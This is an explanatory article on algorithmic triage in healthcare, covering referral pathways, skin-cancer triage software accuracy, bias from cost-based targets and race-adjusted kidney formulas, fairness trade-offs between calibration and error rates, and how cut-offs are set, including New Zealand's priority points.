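# Algorithmic triage in healthcare: how priority scores route patients away from specialists, and how wrongful exclusions are caught

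## How scores decide who reaches a specialist

Algorithmic triage in healthcare uses a calculated score to decide which patients see a specialist, in what order, and which patients go home or back to the doctor who referred them. Triage itself is much older than computers. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes it as clinicians prioritising patients by urgency and directing them to the right place for care. A score expresses that judgement as a number or a label. A nurse can work out some scores on paper, while others come from machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned patterns from many past images or records. Health services apply scores to photographs of moles, to breast and chest scans, to referral letters, and to the queues for intensive care beds and donor livers.

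A priority score ranks patients by urgency, need or expected benefit. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease or suffer some outcome. Either can determine who gets specialist review, in which a clinician trained in the relevant specialty assesses the patient or the patient's images or records. A wrongful exclusion happens when triage routes a patient away from a specialist review they needed. Most of the dispute about algorithmic triage concerns how often wrongful exclusions happen and whether anyone notices them in time.

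### The route of a referral

Suppose a man shows his general practitioner (GP, the family doctor who makes most referrals in Britain) a patch of skin that has changed. The GP decides whether to refer him and by which route. If she suspects cancer, she uses the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway. On that pathway he should have a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices. A dermatologist may see him in person or judge the patch from photographs (teledermatology). At some hospitals a device named DERM assesses the photographs first.

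If the GP does not suspect cancer but wants a specialist's opinion, the referral is elective, meaning it is for planned rather than emergency care. In England it goes through the NHS e-Referral Service, a national online platform. Hospitals can arrange for a clinician to read each referral before anyone books an appointment. The service's *Referral Assessment Services* presents this review partly as a way to reduce demand on elective care. Its *Quick guide for clinicians reviewing RAS referrals* lists the clinician's options, which include booking now, accepting the patient for office staff to book later, and returning the referral with advice. The service's *Clinical assessment services management* adds passing the patient on to another service and closing the referral because the assessment resolved the problem.

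The hospital may give the man an urgent appointment, put him on the routine list, send him straight for a test, send him to a different service, or discharge him. It may also write back to his GP with advice on treating him, in which case he never joins the hospital's waiting list. In an April 2026 letter to GPs, *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, NHS England's national director for primary care promised a next step within two working days for urgent referrals and five for routine ones. Hospitals were also to bring all elective referrals and requests for advice through one digital entry point per specialty by October 2026, starting with ten specialties.

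The return to the GP is the outcome that doctors dispute. Pulse's *NHS England forced to address public concerns* reported that a national framework had set a target of "diverting" a quarter of referrals in those ten specialties, which critics called rationing. NHS England replied that there was no such target and that the 25% was an estimate of how many patients a consultant could assess and support without an outpatient appointment. In a survey of 712 GPs, respondents estimated that 26% of their hospital referrals came back as unrequested advice, according to *The Week in Numbers to August 22nd* (2026) from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter critical of NHS policy. Some of those patients will have been better off with advice. But a GP's right to refer does not guarantee the patient an appointment, and to the patient, a referral returned with advice is an exclusion from specialist review,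 even if a specialist wrote the advice.

A simple time limit can also exclude patients as effectively as a sophisticated rule, without any score or decision. The e-Referral Service removes a referral from a hospital's worklist after 180 days without action. Its designers added this function to stop long worklists from slowing the system. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), a report by England's patient safety investigators, HSSIB, describes incidents in which referrals disappeared this way before the patient had an appointment and without the hospital's knowledge.

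### Why services triage at all

NICE reports that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent referrals prove to be cancer. These figures imply roughly 720,000 urgent referrals a year, of which about 43,000 are cancer and 677,000 are not.

Specialists are scarce by comparison. A 2021 national review found 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten hospital trusts had no dermatology consultant. By July 2024, the elective backlog in dermatology was 441,000. The shortage often harms patients with psoriasis and other inflammatory skin diseases rather than those with suspicious moles. These diseases can be painful and disabling and usually need a face-to-face appointment, but they carry no cancer deadline, so these patients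 wait while urgent referrals fill the clinics. Dermatology is an acute case of a general shortage. According to Trust the Evidence, about 2.48 million patients across all specialties in England had waited more than 18 weeks in the summer of 2026.

With numbers like these, a service sorts its patients whether or not it has a policy. First come, first served is also a sorting rule, and a poor one for patients with melanoma. A score makes the rule explicit, so anyone with the right data can test it.

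### Points, thresholds and queues

Many scores in use involve no machine learning. In a points system, staff rate the patient on a handful of criteria, each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the total gives the priority. Ireland's National Disability Authority's *Literature review on the prioritisation of referrals in interdisciplinary teams* (2024) reproduces one for occupational therapy. A woman gets 2 points for living alone, 2 for having no home adaptations such as a raised toilet seat, 1 for being in a stable condition, and 1 for slight difficulty in walking. Staff then rate her caregiver's exhaustion and her trouble with washing and dressing, and add those points to the 6 she already has.

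The points in a priority score often come from a committee. *Who's next?* (Barber, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) describes how New Zealand built its score for heart bypass surgery. Clinicians voted on which of two imaginary patients should go first. They answered 53 of these questions in 72 minutes, agreeing unanimously on 17 and settling the rest by discussion, and software then calculated points that fitted their answers. The points therefore reflect what those clinicians agreed was important, and were not fitted to what later happened to real patients. A simple score is not necessarily a sound one. New Zealand had adopted an earlier set of points systems nationwide in 1998, and critics soon called the point values in the earlier bypass score essentially arbitrary.

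The service needs a rule for acting on a patient's score. A threshold rule sends patients on one side of a fixed score to the specialist and the rest elsewhere. Under this rule, the outcome for the man with the changed patch of skin doesn't depend on who else is in the system that week. Where to set the threshold is a separate decision, with its own politics. A ranking rule, such as the one used in the New Zealand system, gives scarce places to the patients with the highest scores, so a patient's chance depends on everyone else who is waiting.

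When a threshold wrongly excludes a patient, there is a record of the exclusion with a score, a date and a letter. Under a ranking, there may be no moment of exclusion to record. If a clinic has ten places a week, and ten new patients who outrank a woman already on the list arrive every week, she never gets in, even though nobody decided to refuse her. The National Disability Authority reports this as a standing criticism of traditional triage, in which low-priority patients may wait indefinitely as more urgent ones keep arriving.

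Many services combine thresholds with ranking. One set of occupational therapy criteria from Quebec uses thresholds to sort people into four bands, the first to be seen within seven days and the last after three months or more. If the service cannot keep up with demand, the bands become a ranking, and people in the last band can wait much longer than three months.

### How much the score decides

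The same score can have very different consequences depending on how a clinician uses it. In the mildest arrangement, the clinician sees the score alongside the referral letter or scan and makes the decision as before.

A hospital can go further and let the score propose a decision that takes effect only when a clinician confirms it. The clinician's check of a case the software has already assessed is called a second read. At two NHS trusts that used software on suspected skin cancers, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the software's proposed discharges, according to evidence that NICE reviewed. These clinicians were clearly not just approving what the software proposed, but it is harder to tell whether their reversals caught cancers or mostly reflected caution.

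On an autonomous pathway, the software discharges or downgrades a patient and no clinician checks that decision. Usually only the lower-risk results go unchecked. With DERM, a dermatologist reviews the images of every patient whom the software labels as having cancer or pre-cancer, while a patient with a benign label leaves the urgent pathway with a result and some advice. Any cancers the software misses will therefore be among the patients no clinician checks. It is unclear how common such arrangements are. RAND Europe notes that parts of the NHS already use AI for triage at the first point of contact, and that little is known about how they are doing so or how well it works.

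### Ten thousand referrals

Judging a score requires a few measures of accuracy, which are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose that of 10,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, 600 (6%) are cancer and 9,400 are not.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the score flags. At a sensitivity of 95%, the score flags 570 of the 600 patients with cancer and misses 30, who are called false negatives. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the score clears. At a specificity of 42%, the score clears 3,948 of the 9,400 patients without cancer and flags the other 5,452.

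| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, goes to the specialist | 570 | 5,452 | 6,022 |
| Cleared, sent away | 30 | 3,948 | 3,978 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,978 people the score sends away, 30 have cancer, or 1 in 133. The negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease, is 3,948 divided by 3,978, or 99.2%.

That last figure needs the most careful interpretation, because it depends on how common cancer is among the patients. A hospital that discharged all 10,000 patients unseen would be right about 9,400 of them, a negative predictive value of 94% without any score. When a disease is rare, almost any way of sending people home will look accurate by this measure. In a clinic where 30% of 10,000 patients had cancer, the same score, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss 150 cancers among the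 3,090 people sent away, and its negative predictive value would fall to 95.1%.

A better test is to compare this with picking the same number of people, 3,978, at random, which would miss about 239 cancers. Missing 30 is a real achievement by comparison, but it still means the hospital missed 30 people with cancer.

The example combines figures from different parts of NICE's guidance and does not describe any one product's record. NICE's outside assessors used the 95% sensitivity as a hypothetical value; the studies they reviewed found sensitivities of 94% to 100% for the DERM software. The manufacturer assumed the 42% specificity in its economic model, based on real-world data; published studies found specificities from 45% to about 73%. A specificity of 73.3% would change "1 in 133" to "1 in 231", because the same 30 missed cancers would be among 6,920 people sent away. The example also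 treats every patient as eligible, although the software cannot assess about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, such as those under hair or nails. It also counts one lesion per person, although some people have several.

### Delay, and the fair comparison

What happens to the 30 patients depends on where the score sends them. Someone sent home with clear instructions on which changes to watch for may be back within weeks. Someone moved from the urgent list to the routine one will still see a specialist, but later, and with a melanoma the delay may be critical. Wrongful exclusion therefore includes under-triage (giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants) whenever the extra wait does harm.

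Clinicians working without any score already cause such delays. HSSIB's *Interim report* (2026) on specialist advice services describes a man with epilepsy and repeated seizures whose GP asked neurologists for advice. After a month with no reply, the GP sent an urgent referral, which went unanswered for more than six weeks. The man died after a seizure at home while he waited. The coroner named several factors in his care and referred to both delays. A GP told the investigators about another patient, whose several referrals for a suspected skin cancer each came back with advice that a specialist had based on a photograph. The patient saw a specialist more than six months later and had a melanoma, which was more advanced by then.

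Human priority ratings can also be inconsistent. In a rehabilitation programme cited by the National Disability Authority, professionals disagreed on 30% of priority ratings both before and after training. The company behind DERM told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers are mistakenly sent to routine lists, where patients can wait up to 12 months. The company sells the proposed remedy, so its figure needs independent confirmation, but an algorithm's errors should be compared with those of human triage.

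That comparison is with the triage patients get now, including its waits. Dermatologists also miss some cancers. In one study in NICE's review, face-to-face assessment had a sensitivity of 93.8%, which would mean 37 missed cancers in the 10,000-referral example. In another, teledermatology had a sensitivity of 97.0%, or 18 missed cancers. These studies are small for this purpose. The confidence interval for teledermatology runs from 88.7% to 99.5%, or from 68 missed cancers to 3. We can't tell from these figures whether a score that misses 30 would be better or worse than the service it replaces.

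A fair comparison must count both missed cancers and patients whose condition worsens on a waiting list because specialists are busy with people who turn out to be well. Investigators of triage harm tend not to measure the harm from waiting. HSSIB acknowledged that delays in reaching specialists were harming patients, but examining the risks of not expanding advice services was outside its remit.

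## What the score predicts and whom it underrates

In the skin cancer example, the score predicted what the service cared about, whether a patient had cancer, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out. Many scores instead predict something easier to find in a database, such as next year's medical bills, and the service treats the prediction as a measure of need. The quantity a score predicts is called its target. A score can predict its target accurately and still send away the wrong people if the target reflects need better in some patients than in others.

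### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case comes from the United States, where health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The score is used to select patients for these programmes, much as it would be in a queue for referral to a specialist.

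At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent the family doctor some background on the patient and asked whether the programme would help. Doctors got no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile.

The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Its developers left race out. They designed it to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable target because the programme aimed partly to save money and sicker patients generally cost more. Insurers also keep good records of cost, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health.

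The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with equal scores. The software predicted costs well, so anyone who checked its predictions only against costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

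However, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

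The explanation is that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. They spent less on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, a patient who had struggled to see a specialist got a lower score as a result, which then made extra help harder to get.

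To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group that qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure relies on the number of chronic conditions as a stand-in for need. A condition counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Black patients had less access to doctors, the count probably understates their illness and the real gap was wider.

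The family doctors could have corrected the score, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%. Asking a clinician to confirm a score's suggestions is therefore weak protection against a badly chosen target, at least when the score also determines which patients the clinician considers.

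### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table shows what each version captured among the patients at or above its 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
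| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three versions predicted well enough that a developer could have defended any of them. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost captured about four percentage points less of the cost and about four points more of the illness, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The researchers achieved this by choosing a better target and needed no special statistical technique for fairness.

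The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was in a test model's predictions, not in the care patients received or in who got a place. When the paper came out, the company and the researchers were planning to put improvements into a future version.

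Researchers have since used the case to study inputs as well as targets. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* ("label bias" is the technical name for this fault) uses it to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients are selected. The choice of target also matters well beyond American insurance data. For example, a score for donor livers that counts only the first five years of benefit leaves out any benefit after that.

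### The race term in kidney function

The care-management software underrated Black patients even though it left race out, whereas kidney medicine used a formula that included race. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which they calculate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. A low eGFR means the kidneys are failing. In 1999, researchers modified one of the equations to adjust the results of Black patients. According to the Associated Press' *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they relied on studies with small numbers of Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. HCPLive (2026) reports that before 2021 laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

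The adjustment made Black patients look healthier. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that a Black patient got a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level. The Root reports that the adjustment inflated eGFR by 16% to 21%.

That was enough to deprive people of years of waiting time. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant when the eGFR falls to 20. If a woman's eGFR would be 18 without the race term, the laboratory reports a figure between 21 and 22 with it. Her waiting time does not start until her kidneys deteriorate further, to an unadjusted figure of about 17. The formula also delayed referrals to kidney specialists, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, so the same inflated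 number could keep her from seeing a specialist and then from joining the transplant list.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based eGFR formulas for its purposes on 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost because of these formulas, so from 5 January 2023 the network gave kidney transplant programmes a year to review their whole waiting lists and request that time for them. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, gives these dates and notes that programmes must still assess every new candidate. To qualify, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American and have a record of an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. Under a revision by OPTN (2025), programmes must also tell candidates the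 result of a request within 10 business days of receiving it.

In the latest count, which covers January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 candidates received credit, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The credits totalled 51,061 years. The median was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4, so some patients must have recovered far more than the median. By the end of the study period, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney.

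Khazanchi's team compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.1 a month. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, which suggests that the decline had little to do with the policy.

Waiting time helps determine patients' rank, so moving some up must move others down. If every additional kidney for Black candidates would otherwise have gone to another candidate, the other candidates' transplant rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings, because they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. The study estimated an increase of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the overall transplant rate was rising anyway.

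Most Black candidates received no credit. Khazanchi told the Associated Press that fewer than one in three received it. The totals in HealthDay's summary work out to about 37%, so the two figures probably use different denominators. Some candidates had no early test to correct, because doctors first diagnosed their kidney disease when their kidneys failed. Others may have been tested years earlier in a different health system, and their transplant programme may have lacked the staff to find the results. Because the remedy depends on old records, it works least well for patients whose care was patchy, and they may have lost the most.

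The credit also helps only people who reach the waiting list. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports that in a national study of 720,348 patients referred for a transplant, only 19% completed the evaluation and 48% never started it. Restored waiting time doesn't help that 48%, or patients whose inflated eGFR meant that no doctor referred them.

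### Testing a score by group

Removing race from the formula was the right fix for eGFR, but it would not have helped the care-management software, which never used race. A tester therefore has to find out which fault a score has. Three common faults are a wrong target, unequal inputs, and too few cases from a group.

Testers can detect that a score predicts the wrong target by checking whether one group of patients is sicker than another at the same score. This test exposed the problem with the cost score. It requires a measure of illness separate from the target, because checking a cost score against actual costs cannot show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

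Unequal inputs can do harm even when the target is right. Suppose a score for heart disease uses a patient's earlier diagnoses and treats a blank in the record as a sign of good health. A man who has rarely seen a doctor has many blanks, so his score is too low. Records can also differ between groups because some patients' notes contain stigmatizing labels. Checking calibration by group can detect this fault. A score is calibrated if about 10% of the patients it rates at 10% risk turn out to have the disease. If the figure is 10% in one group and 15% in another, the score underrates the second group. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic organisation that made a complaint of this kind about SOFA, an organ failure score. The organisation cited studies in which SOFA mispredicted deaths among Black and white patients in a pattern likely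 to divert resources from Black patients.

A score can pass the calibration test even when it has better data on one group than another. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 ill people in each. The first group has detailed records, so the score can separate 200 patients with a 40% risk from 800 with a 2.5% risk. The second group has thin records, so the score can only separate 200 patients with a 15% risk from 800 with an 8.75% risk. All these percentages are correct, but if the service sees only patients with a risk above 20%, it finds 80 of the 100 ill people in the first group and none in the second. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the same effect. Groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, which puts them at a disadvantage when a service selects the highest scores. Only a test of sensitivity by group would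 reveal the problem here.

Sensitivity by group is also the natural test when developers had too few cases from a group. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, another estimate of kidney function, is based on data from 249 white men, but doctors have used it for nearly five decades to set drug doses for patients of every kind. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for replacing it. Developers of software for skin lesions similarly have too few images of dark skin.

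A shortage of cases weakens the test of a score as well as the score itself. If a study includes only 20 people with cancer from a group and the score flags 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A company could therefore honestly report finding no significant difference between groups even if the score was missing three times as many cancers in one as in the other.

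### When the tests disagree

A score can pass one of these tests and fail another without any fault in its target, inputs or training data. This happens whenever a disease is more common in one group than in another. In the invented example below, the score gives each patient a risk of either 5% or 50%, and the service sees the patients at 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 5% | 900, of whom 45 are ill | 500, of whom 25 are ill |
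| Patients scored at 50% | 100, of whom 50 are ill | 500, of whom 250 are ill |
| Disease rate | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| Ill patients flagged (sensitivity) | 50 of 95 (53%) | 250 of 275 (91%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 905 (6%) | 250 of 725 (34%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since in both groups 5% of patients with a score of 5% are ill, as are 50% of those with a score of 50%. Yet it misses nearly half of the ill patients in Group A and fewer than a tenth of those in Group B, while healthy people in Group B have far more unnecessary appointments than those in Group A.

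Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that no cleverer score could avoid the conflict, apart from two special cases. The argument is short. Let *p* be the disease rate in a group, *x* the average score of its healthy members and *y* the average score of its ill members. If the score is calibrated, the average score across the whole group must equal the disease rate:

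(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

Rearranging gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), unless *y* is 1. Suppose that the score's errors are also equal across the groups, so that healthy people in both groups have the same average score *x*, and ill people in both have the same average score *y*. Then the left-hand side is the same for both groups, so the right-hand side must be too, which requires equal disease rates. The only other way to satisfy the first equation in both groups is for *x* to be 0 and *y* to be 1, meaning the score is never wrong.

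The conflict also arises when a score has equal error rates across groups. Suppose the 6% and 30% cancer rates in the 10,000-referral example belonged to two groups of patients. A flagged patient would have a 9.5% chance of cancer in the first group and a 41% chance in the second, and a cleared patient's chance would be about six times as high in the second group as in the first. The same all-clear letter would be much less reassuring for patients in the second group.

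This dispute became famous outside medicine when journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The score's maker replied that it was calibrated. Both sides could be right about the numbers, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to illustrate the conflict.

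For patients turned away, sensitivity by group is the more important measure, because it shows what share of ill patients the service missed. But unequal sensitivity does not prove unfair treatment. The 45 ill patients missed in Group A are scattered among 900 people with a 5% risk. To find them, the service would have to see all 900, and it would then be refusing patients in Group B who have the same risk. Whether that is fair is a moral question that cannot be settled with these figures. The service can still use low sensitivity to decide where to look for a remedy that avoids this trade-off, such as a further test or better records for Group A.

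Calibration and error rates are also both calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth. Loftus and colleagues point out that a score can satisfy either condition and still preserve a bias already in the data. The care-management software, for example, was well calibrated for cost. A service should therefore decide whether the target is a good measure of need before debating which kind of equality to require.

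All of these tests require a record of which group each patient belongs to. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Removing race from a formula, as the transplant network did, is different from removing it from the data used to check the formula. In July 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping race and ethnicity from Medicare's mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres appear better or worse with no change in their care. Without race data, a fault like the one in the cost score would also be harder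 to find, because the researchers who found it needed to know which patients were Black.

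## How the cut-off is set and moved

Even a service with a sound score has to choose how high a patient must score to get an appointment. It can set the cut-off by weighing the harm of wrongly turning patients away against the harm of wrongly accepting them, or it can set it wherever the appointments run out. The same patient can be accepted under one method and turned away under the other, and the rejection letter may look the same either way.

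### Weighing a miss against an unneeded appointment

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having the disease. Let c_FP be the cost of an unneeded appointment (FP stands for "false positive") and c_FN the cost of a missed case. If the service refers the patient, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the appointment was unneeded, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. If it sends the patient away, there is a chance of *p* that it has missed a case, and the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Referral is the better choice when

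*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The cut-off depends only on how many times worse a miss is than an unneeded appointment. If a committee judges a miss to be 200 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/201, and the service should see anyone whose chance of disease is above about 0.5%. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 2%.

An unneeded appointment takes up the specialist's time, worries the patient and sometimes leaves a biopsy scar. When a patient who needs a specialist is missed, the delay causes extra harm, but less than the whole harm of the disease. No experiment can settle how many unneeded appointments are as bad as one late diagnosis.

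Every cut-off implies a ratio, even if the service declines to choose one. When NICE rewrote its guideline on suspected cancer in 2015, it built the recommendations around a 3% risk. On this formula, a 3% cut-off implies that a miss is about 32 times as bad as an unneeded referral (97 divided by 3). Calculating the implied ratio is a useful check, since a committee that is comfortable with a 3% cut-off may find the ratio harder to defend.

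The formula also assumes that the risk score is calibrated. If a score gives a risk of 0.4% to patients whose real risk is 1%, a service with a 0.5% cut-off will turn away people it meant to see.

### When the number of places sets the line

Suppose a clinic has 100 places a month and receives 200 referrals a month in the spring, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. It fills its places by accepting everyone who scores above 50. By the autumn, 250 referrals arrive each month with the same spread of scores, so the clinic has to accept only those above 60. A woman who scores 55 would have got an appointment in the spring but does not get one in the autumn, although nothing about her has changed. If a specialist then leaves and the number of places falls to 75, the cut-off rises to 70.

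The clinic may publish its line as a threshold rule, but in practice it is using a ranking rule.

There is nothing improper about considering capacity. In a full clinic, each appointment costs another patient theirs, and the formula can include that loss. If λ is the harm to the patient who loses the place, referral is worthwhile when

*p* > (c_FP + λ) / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case is still 200 times as bad as an unneeded appointment, and a lost place (λ) is three times as bad as one, the cut-off rises from 0.5% to 4/201, or about 2%. A hospital that set its cut-off this way could publish its estimate of λ for others to dispute. If it instead sets the cut-off to fill the places it has, nobody has to estimate the harm to the patients below it.

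### New Zealand's points

*Explicit priority-setting in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Cumming and Tenbensel, 2024) describes how New Zealand has tried to ration planned care openly since the 1990s. Hospitals used to schedule operations largely on a first-come, first-served basis, adjusted for doctors' subjective views of urgency. A 1993 report for a government committee found that there were no agreed criteria for who was on the waiting lists and that some people on them might no longer need surgery. The committee planned to abolish the lists. Doctors would score every patient, and hospitals would book those above a threshold for treatment within a fixed time and return the rest to their GPs, who could refer them again if they got worse.

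The scoring tools became known as the Clinical Priority Assessment Criteria. Each covered one operation, such as cataract removal, or a group of them, such as general surgery. The points typically measured how severe the condition was, how much the patient stood to benefit, and what would happen if treatment was delayed. Early versions also gave weight to whether the patient could work, care for dependants or live independently. The designers argued over whether to include age, and at first did so only for heart bypass surgery. They rejected points for time spent waiting, because these could move a less impaired patient ahead of a more impaired one.

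These points are not probabilities, so the formula above cannot turn them into a cut-off. The designers planned both a clinical threshold and a financial one, but Cumming and Tenbensel describe the result as a "circular process" in which the threshold was whatever a local health board could meet with its resources. A national strategy in 2000 allowed a six-month wait for a specialist assessment and another six months for treatment, and the required score depended on what hospitals could deliver in that time. The government later shortened both limits to four months and withheld some funding from boards that missed their targets. A board with too few surgeons could still comply by raising its threshold.

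A 2011 flow chart from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, *Intended process for managing a patient referral for scheduled services*, shows two cut-offs. A specialist first read the GP's referral and decided whether the hospital needed to see the patient and could do so within six months. After the appointment, if the patient needed an operation, the specialist scored the patient with a national tool and could override the result in unusual circumstances. Patients just below the second cut-off could be reviewed every six months.

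Clinicians grade these referrals, and no software reads them or makes decisions on its own. New Zealand's experience therefore provides evidence about cut-offs but little about machine learning.

### Whether explicit points are fairer

Defenders of points systems usually argue that stated points are fairer than the private judgement of whoever opens the referral letter. When Barber and colleagues built New Zealand's later points systems, they began by asking each clinician to rank about a dozen patient descriptions. The clinicians were often surprised by how much their rankings differed.

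Points can reduce that variation. Cumming and Tenbensel describe a pilot of a general surgery tool in which surgeons using the points agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, more than surgeons relying on judgement alone. But only 15 of the country's 240 general surgeons took part. The developers asked all 240 for comments, and 77 replied. Most supported the tool and a minority strongly opposed it. One worry was that some patients would exaggerate how much their condition affected their lives while others would play it down.

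Hospitals have a poor record of using points to decide who gets treated. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the first national tools "were widely judged to have been failures", and a 2004 review found that hospitals in different regions used the bypass score very differently. Two of the Barber group own the software behind the replacement tools, so they had an interest in finding fault with the old ones. Cumming and Tenbensel, who had no such stake, reach a similar conclusion about the system as a whole. Boards chose different tools and thresholds. Some doctors scored patients fully and treated them in order of score, some stopped adding points once a patient reached the threshold, and others kept sorting patients into urgent, semi-urgent and routine.

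Patients with the same score can have unequal access to surgery if cut-offs differ between areas. Surgeons in two cities may both give a man 60 points, but he will have his operation if he lives where the cut-off is 55 and be sent back to his GP if he lives where it is 65. In theory, a common score at least makes that unfairness measurable, but New Zealand used different scoring tools, so nobody could measure it accurately.

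Researchers also found that doctors gamed the system, with the financial threshold influencing the scores they gave. A surgeon who knows the threshold is 60 has a reason to reassess a patient who scores 57. If the number of places is fixed, a patient who gets in on an inflated score takes a place from someone else, probably a patient whose doctor scores strictly. The scores also did not always reflect suffering, since many tools showed no correlation with patients' quality of life.

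For most of this period, hospitals used the points more to decide who got operations than who got first appointments. The Auditor-General's office found in *Achieving nationally consistent clinical assessment* that hospitals used different methods to choose which referred patients to see, and suggested that credible national tools would help. It also noted that surgeons who read referrals in the evening could not easily telephone the GP, and were likely to accept some patients unnecessarily because they were wary of declining anyone based only on a letter.

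*National Referral Prioritization tool for first specialist assessment* (Gwynne-Jones, Wilson and McEwan, 2020) reports one orthopaedic department's trial of a later tool for grading referral letters. The tool includes a score for how much the condition affects the patient's life. The department graded four months of referrals both with the tool and with the old categories of urgent, semi-urgent and routine. Scores ranged from 23 to 99 and averaged 60.1, and different surgeons scored consistently. The department accepted 305 referrals (49%) using the tool and would have accepted 493 (79%) using the old categories.

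The difference of 188 patients depends as much on the chosen threshold as on the tool, since a lower threshold would have accepted more of them. The researchers consider this an advantage because a hospital can finely adjust the threshold to match its capacity. That is harder with a category like "routine", which can hold hundreds of unranked patients. A finer score therefore ranks patients better but also makes it easier to turn more of them away. The patients most likely to lose out had foot and ankle problems, carpal tunnel syndrome (a trapped nerve at the wrist) or other arm conditions. Consistent scoring benefits these patients only if a low score means they can safely wait, and agreement between surgeons cannot establish that.

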